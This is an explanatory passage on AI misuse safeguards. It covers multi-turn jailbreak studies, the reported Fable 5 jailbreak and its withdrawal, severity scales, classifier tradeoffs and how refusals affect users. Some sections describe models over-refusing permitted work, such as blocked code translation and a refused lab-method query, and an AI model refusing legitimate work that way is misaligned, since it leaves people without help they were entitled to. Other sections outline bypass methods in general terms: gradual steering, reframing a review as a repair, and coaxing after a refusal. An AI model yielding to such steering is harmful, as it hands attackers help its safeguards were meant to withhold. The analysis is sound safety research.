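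odds of an attacker, given the claim = odds before × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | honest user)

A user's stated reason for a request is reassuring only if honest users give such reasons more often than attackers do. Anyone can type one, so attackers can give them just as often, in which case the reason should not affect how much the assistant trusts the user. If attackers give them more often, because they need a cover story and honest people seldom explain themselves, a stated reason should count slightly against the user. But an assistant that ignored every stated reason would be much less useful to the nurses, novelists and inspectors who are telling the truth.

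A pharmacist deals with this by asking for a prescription, which is evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's approved access for security workers uses the same idea. The approach suits a profession with employers and credentials, but would be hard to extend to everyone with a good reason to ask about explosives or power stations.

In an earlier briefing on malicious use, GAO wrote that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told an interviewer that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Better technology may not solve the problem, because a human expert who saw only the same messages would often be unable to tell either.

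A company can avoid the problem of judging motive by refusing anything that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This works for instructions that few people need, such as how to build a bomb, but works badly for the rest of an attack plan, much of which is ordinary facts about places, dates and equipment.

### Five turns on biological weapons

Companies guard biology more heavily than explosives or the electrical grid, but patient questioning can get past those safeguards too. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the Wall Street Journal first reported in July 2026. Cisco's researchers gradually steered conversations around the models' restrictions and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

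Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. The 88% is also a maximum, not the typical rate. And "information about biological weapons" can cover anything from history to laboratory technique, so a high rate needn't mean that the models gave dangerous help. However, Constantin mentions that hundreds of users had asked about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of ChatGPT's responses "dangerously accurate".

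FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for biology that same month. This is compatible with Cisco's result because FAR.AI used fixed messages, so it could not approach the subject step by step as Cisco's researchers did.

A series of mild questions is hard to judge because each is only weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that each question is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty. After one question the odds have barely moved. After ten, if the questions count as independent evidence, they have risen by a factor of:

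1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

There are still about 1,700 honest users for every attacker, so a company that blocked everyone at this point would mostly be blocking students and people who had read something alarming in the news. If it waited for stronger evidence, the attacker might have the answers by then. Real questions also aren't independent. Someone writing a thriller about an epidemic will ask many suspicious questions for one innocent reason, so the tenth question adds much less evidence than the first.

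Gradual steering also affects the model itself. Each request is a small step from the last one, which the model has already answered, and its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time covers only one of these steps. For this reason, OpenAI has given its safeguards more context from past conversations, but a longer record also contains more material that can make honest users look suspicious.

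### Old information, put together quickly

GAO says the information it obtained wasn't new, but the assistants combined it into viable plans within hours. GAO would have expected this to take weeks or months. Its finding suggests that Anthropic gave an incomplete defence when it dismissed some of the outputs in the reported Fable 5 jailbreak as general information from public sources.

A chatbot can help someone plan an attack even if it only selects and organizes information that is already available. The planner has to find the relevant facts, discard the wrong ones and apply the rest to a particular place. People without training are most likely to fail at this, and GAO argues that AI helps them by filling gaps in their knowledge. Slow preparation also gives a person time to lose interest and gives others time to notice.

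GAO didn't measure how much the assistants helped. All four of its tests used an assistant, and no second group of investigators attempted the same task with only a search engine. The UK institute made that comparison in its study of laboratory protocols, so its estimate is more reliable than GAO's "weeks or months". An assistant also shortens only the planning. The attacker still has to buy materials, build something that works without getting caught, and discover the kind of mistakes that GAO found when it visited the sites.

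ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with help from a leading company's model. These cases show that people try to use assistants to plan attacks and build weapons, but not how much the assistants contributed.

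GAO's finding of faster planning is plausible, and I expect the gain to be largest for people who could not have organised the material themselves. Harm is therefore better judged by whether the same person would have managed without the assistant, and how long it would have taken, than by whether the material was already on the internet.

### One run per assistant

GAO ran each test once. A single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% for that assistant, using a one-sided 95% limit. The four successes together are stronger evidence. If all four assistants were equally easy to get past, a success rate below about 47% would have less than about a 5% chance of producing four successes in a row (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The assistants probably weren't equally easy to get past, and they faced different scenarios, so this calculation supports a conclusion only about the group, not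 about Claude or Grok in particular.

FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to comparing the models. The objection is fair, since an assistant that helped with the grid might have refused to help with a bomb. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings, although ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request. The company added that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail.

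All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, according to Mascaro. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI said it was working to make each new model safer.

The models have changed since GAO's tests. OpenAI alone has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and, the day before GAO published, GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI's results from July give some reason to think that Claude and ChatGPT had become hard to jailbreak on explosives, at least with fixed prompts, while Gemini and Grok had not. But fixed prompts failed against all four assistants in GAO's tests too, and the investigators succeeded only when they improvised. To find out whether the newer products are better, someone would have to repeat the covert tests, preferably several times on each assistant and with both scenarios.

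FedScoop quoted Walsh as concluding that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, is due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be on the risks of AI.

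## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on 9 June 2026, five months before GAO published its results. Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw it from all users because the US government had responded to a reported jailbreak by imposing export controls. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

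### From release to return

Anthropic released two products that Tuesday, both running on the same underlying model. Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

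Accounts differ on how the news reached the White House. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, collects the press reports. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary about the vulnerabilities. Sources told the Financial Times that Jassy had raised broader concerns about advanced models. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable withdrawn.

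The order arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government seems to have intended this. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not keep the model available under such an order.

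Anthropic's other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Users regained access on 1 July, almost three weeks after losing it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

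### What the Amazon report showed

Few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government have read the report. Katie Moussouris read it after Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She founded Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She gave her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

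The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

A test usually has to trigger the original flaw to show that a repair has worked. This may be why Anthropic called one of the outputs a demonstration of an exploit, while Moussouris described test scripts. She regards finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair as the everyday work of defence, and thought an export control was far out of proportion. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the technique easy to use but believed Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

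Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the report, so the letter doesn't corroborate her account of what the researchers did, though it is good evidence of how much security professionals wanted the model.

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. For the single exploit, Anthropic tried eight models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

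### The government's case

The government published no technical assessment. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made its case most fully in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, they expose a model that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous. He said that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model.

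This argument applies even if the particular flaws were trivial. Mowshowitz summarises the best version of it with the example of a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, where the open cage matters more than the flowers. If a simple change to a request gets Fable to do something it had just refused, the same change might also bring out abilities that weaker models lack.

Anthropic's published comparison can't rule that out, because it covers only the flaws in the report by Amazon's researchers. They used known and planted flaws, which other models could find too, so their results couldn't show whether the technique worked on harder ones. Mowshowitz proposed testing this on real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the software with Fable and the reported technique, without knowing where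 the flaw was, and others would try with the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique gave no uplift.

Anthropic had disclosed stronger evidence of weakness in Fable than Amazon's when it launched the model. CNAS cites Fable's model card, which reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic did not consider this jailbreak universal, but the testers had found universal jailbreaks in every other system they tried. Their result would have been a better reason for concern than a few repaired bugs.

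Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. Senator Mark Warner pointed to what he called the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and to its willingness to weaken other export controls. Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government. No published evidence settles the question, but the government left GPT-5.5 on sale, even though Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

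Mowshowitz thought the order was absurd, but for political reasons he believed Anthropic should have taken Fable down voluntarily while it argued its case. On the technical evidence, a short pause to run an experiment like his would have been defensible, but a ban on every foreign user, imposed on a Friday evening without details of the concern, is much harder to justify.

### Dual use and the safety margin

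Because so much security work is dual use, after Fable's return Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block. The list divides requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
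| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Most of what Fable did for Amazon's researchers belongs in the last two groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Eight weaker models could produce it, but Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so calling that output "routine" understates its seriousness.

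The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other models can do. This makes requests hard for a classifier to sort. A request to search some code doesn't indicate whether the code contains an easy flaw or one that only Fable would find, so two users could send the same words and belong in different risk groups.

Anthropic handles such uncertainty with a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The bookshop might have its assistant refuse to discuss anything after chapter ten, although most of what happens there wouldn't spoil the ending. A customer who gets the assistant to name a hotel in chapter eleven has got past the safeguard but still doesn't know who the murderer is.

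Anthropic calls this kind of success a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which obtains one dangerous kind of help, and a universal jailbreak. It classes all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor. Anthropic had given Fable a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

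Blocking many harmless requests as a safety margin makes embarrassing reports more likely. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who gets round one of these blocks can present this as a failure to stop something harmful. If Fable had reviewed code for security problems when asked, as GPT-5.5 did, Amazon's researchers would have had no block to bypass.

Widening a classifier's safety margin makes it block more harmless requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier scores each request and blocks everything above a threshold. Scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the harmful ones average three points higher. A threshold halfway between the averages misses 6.7% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering it enough to miss only 1% of harmful requests would block 25% of harmless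 ones. The percentages would differ for a real classifier, but the tradeoff exists whenever the two curves overlap.

### Repairing code without finding flaws

Mowshowitz's main technical claim was that no one could fix the reported jailbreak. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and anyone who compares the code before and after the repair can see where the flaw was. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, noting that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published security patch. Mowshowitz concluded that the company had to either stop blocking requests to look for flaws or take away much of Fable's ability to write code.

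In terms of the bell curves, he was claiming that the two sets of scores overlap completely, because an attacker's request for a repair looks just like a defender's. A classifier that caught 99% of the attackers would also block 99% of the defenders. If the averages were five points apart, it would block only 0.4% of the defenders.

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable still writes code, so the strict version of Mowshowitz's argument was wrong. He was more accurate in his first reaction, the day after the order, when he wrote that Anthropic should easily be able to block any one exploit.

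A weaker version of the argument still holds, because Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as he and Moussouris had predicted. The company gives no figure for the increase, so an outsider can't tell whether it is closer to 0.4% or 25%.

The 99% figure also applies only to the reported technique. An attacker who used a different one might get through, just as the UK institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. Separating the technique Amazon's researchers used from most ordinary programming in less than three weeks is a real achievement, but Anthropic still has no way to tell attackers from defenders, because a classifier can learn to recognise a technique without detecting why someone wants a repair.

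When the new classifier blocks a request, it sends the request to Opus 4.8, as happens with biology questions. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in the Amazon report, so for those flaws the classifier mostly changes which model finds them. It gives real protection only against misuse of the skills that Fable has and Opus lacks. Losing access to those skills also hurts defenders the most, because they most need a better model for the flaws that weaker ones miss.

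Moussouris made this complaint after the model's return, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, and that other American companies would now make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid the same treatment. She did not measure the slowdown, but Anthropic's own admission supports her claim that defenders are being slowed down.

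Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when the department ordered it withdrawn.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun to draft one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

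The level depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
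- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took specialists months and remains confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total determines the initial level. Assessors can then raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

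Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into systems all over the world that nobody knew how to defend. The capability gain and the overall rating would have been high. The same jailbreak today would give the attacker nothing new, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain would be zero, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

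IT Brief New Zealand reports two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would rate CJS-4. A database attack copied from common tutorials would rate CJS-0.

Applied to the Amazon report, the scale shows that the two sides disagreed about capability gain. The technique was easy to use, and by mid-June anyone could read about it, so it would score high on the last two criteria. If Anthropic is right that eight other models could do the same, the capability gain is zero and those scores don't count. If the technique could also bring out skills that only Mythos-class models have, the gain is above zero, the other scores count, and the rating could be serious. An experiment like the one Mowshowitz proposed would settle which is true.

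Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the rule about capability gain gives its own incident the lowest possible rating. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is a poor reason to withdraw a product. Its drawback is that as competitors release stronger models with weak safeguards, the baseline rises and the same jailbreak of Claude is rated less severe, even if the total danger from AI has grown. A low rating means only that this model adds little to that danger. The model's answer may still be harmful, because many organisations leave well-known flaws unrepaired for years.

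CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria shortly before the controls ended. Two of them, how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on and how widely it could spread, resemble Anthropic's. The third is how dangerous the resulting content is, taking into account whether it was already available. The fourth, which CNAS calls depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single message or also in long conversations and extended tasks. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale because an attacker who can keep a model working for hours can do much more than one who gets a single answer.

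CNAS also wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before anyone decides on a response. In June, the public evidence of what other models could do came from Anthropic, whose own product was at stake.

### Pliny's claims

Besides Amazon's researchers, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also reported a bypass. Soon after the launch, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents together. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be Fable's system prompt.

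Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It questioned where the outputs came from and whether they were new, and argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly every language model. The separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks were still working. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent use more widely and found no case of anyone getting past these classifiers to obtain truly dangerous content.

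The security expert Bruce Schneier was less charitable, writing simply in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a safeguard. The model's own refusals are one too, and if the screenshots that did come from Fable show it answering what it had refused, Pliny got past them. Refusals may be the main safeguard for subjects such as psychological manipulation, which the cybersecurity and biology classifiers don't cover.

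Anthropic has the stronger argument on the dangers that worry governments most, because Pliny's published examples apparently contained no dangerous details. They would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's severity scale. The leaked system prompt wouldn't count, because Anthropic already publishes its system prompts. But only Anthropic can search its traffic, so outsiders can't check the company's review of it.

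### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

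The release pause, which affects finished models and pushed back some launches, is separate from another delay described in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

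In June, Anthropic called Fable's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied. The November announcement is consistent with this, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable successor. A jailbreak that gets only routine help from today's model could get much more dangerous help from the next. A wider safety margin would block even more ordinary programming. Better classifiers are the only way to reduce both the danger from jailbreaks and the number of ordinary requests blocked.

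Anthropic protested against the June order, but said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it did so under a law with a transparent and fair process. Amodei now suggests that Congress could give a federal center the power to decide when a pause in training or deployment is warranted.

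## How blocked requests affect users

Attackers are a tiny minority of the people who use Claude or ChatGPT, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks people who mean no harm. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so the share of its blocks that are right is:

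99 / (99 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

Making the filter stricter soon has little benefit, because few harmful requests are left to catch. If a lower threshold raised the catch rate to 99.9% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the filter would block about one more harmful request and another 5,000 harmless ones. Blocking those harmless requests is easy to justify if the harmful one could have led to an epidemic, but not if its answer was in a textbook.

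In practice, false-positive rates depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic's 2026 weapons classifiers blocked about 0.05% of requests to Claude, whereas OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6 Astra blocked almost 5% of SecureBio's harmless biology requests. If safeguards intervene in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch, someone with 20 sessions a month would average about one intervention a month. But a lawyer might never see one, while a biologist could see them throughout the day.

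### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false positives in biology when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that people could use the model for other work. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

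The company's tests had indicated that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Harmful work in biology can also look a lot like medicine. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

The block affected people who wanted to understand their lab results or symptoms, biology students, healthcare professionals with clinical questions, and programmers. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable on launch day to translate salmon, a widely used program he wrote to measure gene activity from sequencing data, into another programming language. Older Claude models had helped him translate several other programs without much trouble, but Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the request and offered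 to send it to Opus 4.8. The task was ordinary programming, so the program's subject presumably triggered the classifier.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sessions sometimes stopped in the middle of a task, so some users lost more than the blocked answer.

In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version. Before retraining it, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often with the new version.

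If the new classifier still catches everything it should, Anthropic now considers it safe to answer at least 85% of the biology requests blocked at launch. In the example of a million requests, an 85% cut would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked from 5,000 to 750. About 12% of the blocks would then be right, a big improvement, but most blocked users would still be innocent.

A company can reduce false positives by teaching a classifier to tell requests apart better, or by blocking fewer requests of every kind. Anthropic says its classifier became better at subtle distinctions, and that it checked the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests and no results from attempted jailbreaks, so the evidence that users benefited is much stronger than the evidence that protection stayed the same.

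Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next model, applies the 85% fall only to blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement applied it to all biology-related switches. The same page reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, which also have a wide safety margin. These interventions fell partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

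Professional biologists gained little from the August revision. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The following month, the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick met a similar block on another Claude model, as they describe in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked several models to research a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patients' samples so that microbial DNA is easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, an expert in the subject, scored its report 75%. Four open-weight models also answered, and scored between 70% and 85% at their best settings. One of the two top reports cost five cents and took under four minutes.

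This was a single question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers, so the test can't establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists. But this false positive kept no information from anyone, because several models without Anthropic's safeguards supplied it almost for free. Constantinides and Quick also found Claude's refusals inconsistent. In one week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. They advise biologists to keep a backup model, and a user who follows that advice may do more work that no company monitors.

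### Answers from a weaker model

Switching to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, is gentler than refusing because the user still gets an answer. The user also sees a notice of the switch, which DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* also mentions. Without the notice, someone might trust an answer about their lab results more than they should, or conclude that Fable itself was poor at biology. The notice also lets them decide whether to reword the question or use another product.

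By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, so the same block affected users less. Someone asking about a common symptom may hardly notice the difference, but it matters more on long, difficult tasks, where people have the most reason to choose the stronger model.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gives a rough idea of how much blocked requests lower Fable's performance. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, and Fable scored 55.8%. Some of the gap could be chance, and Anthropic may intend to block some of the tasks that were blocked.

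A fallback isn't always possible. In a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. An office worker who leaves an assistant to finish a long job could come back to find it unfinished.

### How an assistant says no

Most blocked users are innocent, so companies have good reason to care how a refusal feels. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant made two requests to each of four mock chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The researchers assigned an innocent motive to one request and a malicious motive to the other. For example, the motive for asking how to light a fire without matches might be to prepare for a camping trip or to destroy evidence.

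GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. One request in each pair got a full answer, and the other got one of four kinds of refusal:

- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out usable details, without mentioning that anything is missing.

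For some participants the chatbots refused all the malicious requests, and for the others they refused all the innocent ones. The table shows how much each kind of refusal changed the average rating, compared with a full answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Willingness to use it again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
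| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did about 60% less damage than a direct refusal on all four measures. Explaining a refusal helped much less, though it made the chatbot seem more open about its decision.

The way the assistant replied accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, while the user's motive accounted for 0.04%. Participants preferred a full answer even when their assigned purpose was malicious, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to what an assistant should refuse.

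Refusals seem to annoy people more when their motives are innocent than when they are malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but the individual terms in their statistical model are misleading. One term covers whether the chatbot treated the request as it should have, which the motive and the reply together already determine, so only the terms' totals mean much. The totals show that a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points among participants with innocent motives and by 2.95 among those with malicious ones, compared with a full answer for the same motive. For partial compliance, the drops were 1.56 and 1.25.

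The participants were role-playing, their requests were mild, and each request received only one reply. Someone with a real deadline or a sick child might react much more strongly, and people in other countries might react differently.

Partial compliance can also mislead users in a way the ratings don't capture. Participants found it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, although it was the only kind of response that hid that it was withholding something. A user who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines could mistake a deliberately vague answer for a complete one. An assistant can avoid this by giving the general information and saying what it has left out, but the study didn't test whether users would like that as much.

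Assistants rarely refuse in the way participants preferred. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They developed a three-layer taxonomy to classify the 3,200 responses: whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the refusal.

The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. Among the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed that the model lacked the ability. About 90% of refusals were explicit. More than half offered other help, and 39% supplied some, such as safer information. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%.

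An assistant that refuses a request on ethical grounds tells the user that the request was wrong, whereas one that cites company policy puts the responsibility on the company. A moral rebuke may suit someone who really wants help with a violent crime, but it insults a nurse or a novelist. It can also harm vulnerable users. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm condemned the request, even though clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

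The requests in this study were harmful, so models may word their refusals differently when they mistakenly refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues studied only the replies, not how users felt about them. Another AI model classified most of the replies. In a sample, it agreed with human markers 95% of the time on whether a reply complied with the request, but only about 81% of the time on whether a refusal implied that the user should do something better instead.

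### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its training in 2025 so that its models would refuse outright less often. Earlier training had taught a model either to answer or to refuse, depending on what the request appeared to be for. The new method, called safe completion, is based on the answer instead. It penalizes harmful content, more heavily when the content is worse, and otherwise rewards usefulness, which can include explaining what the model won't do and offering something safer. Li and colleagues describe the aim as meeting the user's underlying need without giving harmful details.

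OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reported that it made answers safer, especially on dual-use questions, and more helpful. The mistakes the model still made were less severe. These were OpenAI's own tests, but the method has a clear advantage because the assistant doesn't have to guess why someone is asking, which it usually can't know. A student and an attacker who ask how laboratories grow viruses can get the same general explanation, without a working protocol.

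The danger is that safe answers can add up to an unsafe one. Suppose a detective novel has 16 suspects, and the bookshop's assistant may give hints but never name the murderer. A customer learns that the murderer is left-handed, then that the murderer was in the house that night, and so on. If each hint rules out half of the remaining suspects, the number left after *n* hints is:

16 / 2ⁿ

After four hints, only one suspect remains, although no single answer broke the rule. Flat refusals reveal less, but they don't help the many customers who only wanted a hint. An assistant could instead consider its earlier hints before giving another, but it can't do this if the customer asks for each hint from a different account.

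### Verified access and who bears the burden

Companies can reduce the burden on professionals by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. If only one request in a million from verified users is harmful, the filter in the first example would block about 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. Removing the filter for those users would reduce protection very little, as long as the checks are good and nobody steals the accounts.

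Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals to three levels of access, so that teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic also worked with the US government to develop a similar scheme for biologists. It gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while other safeguards stay in place.

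OpenAI also has a scheme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers how an institution is run and how well it controls biological and security risks.

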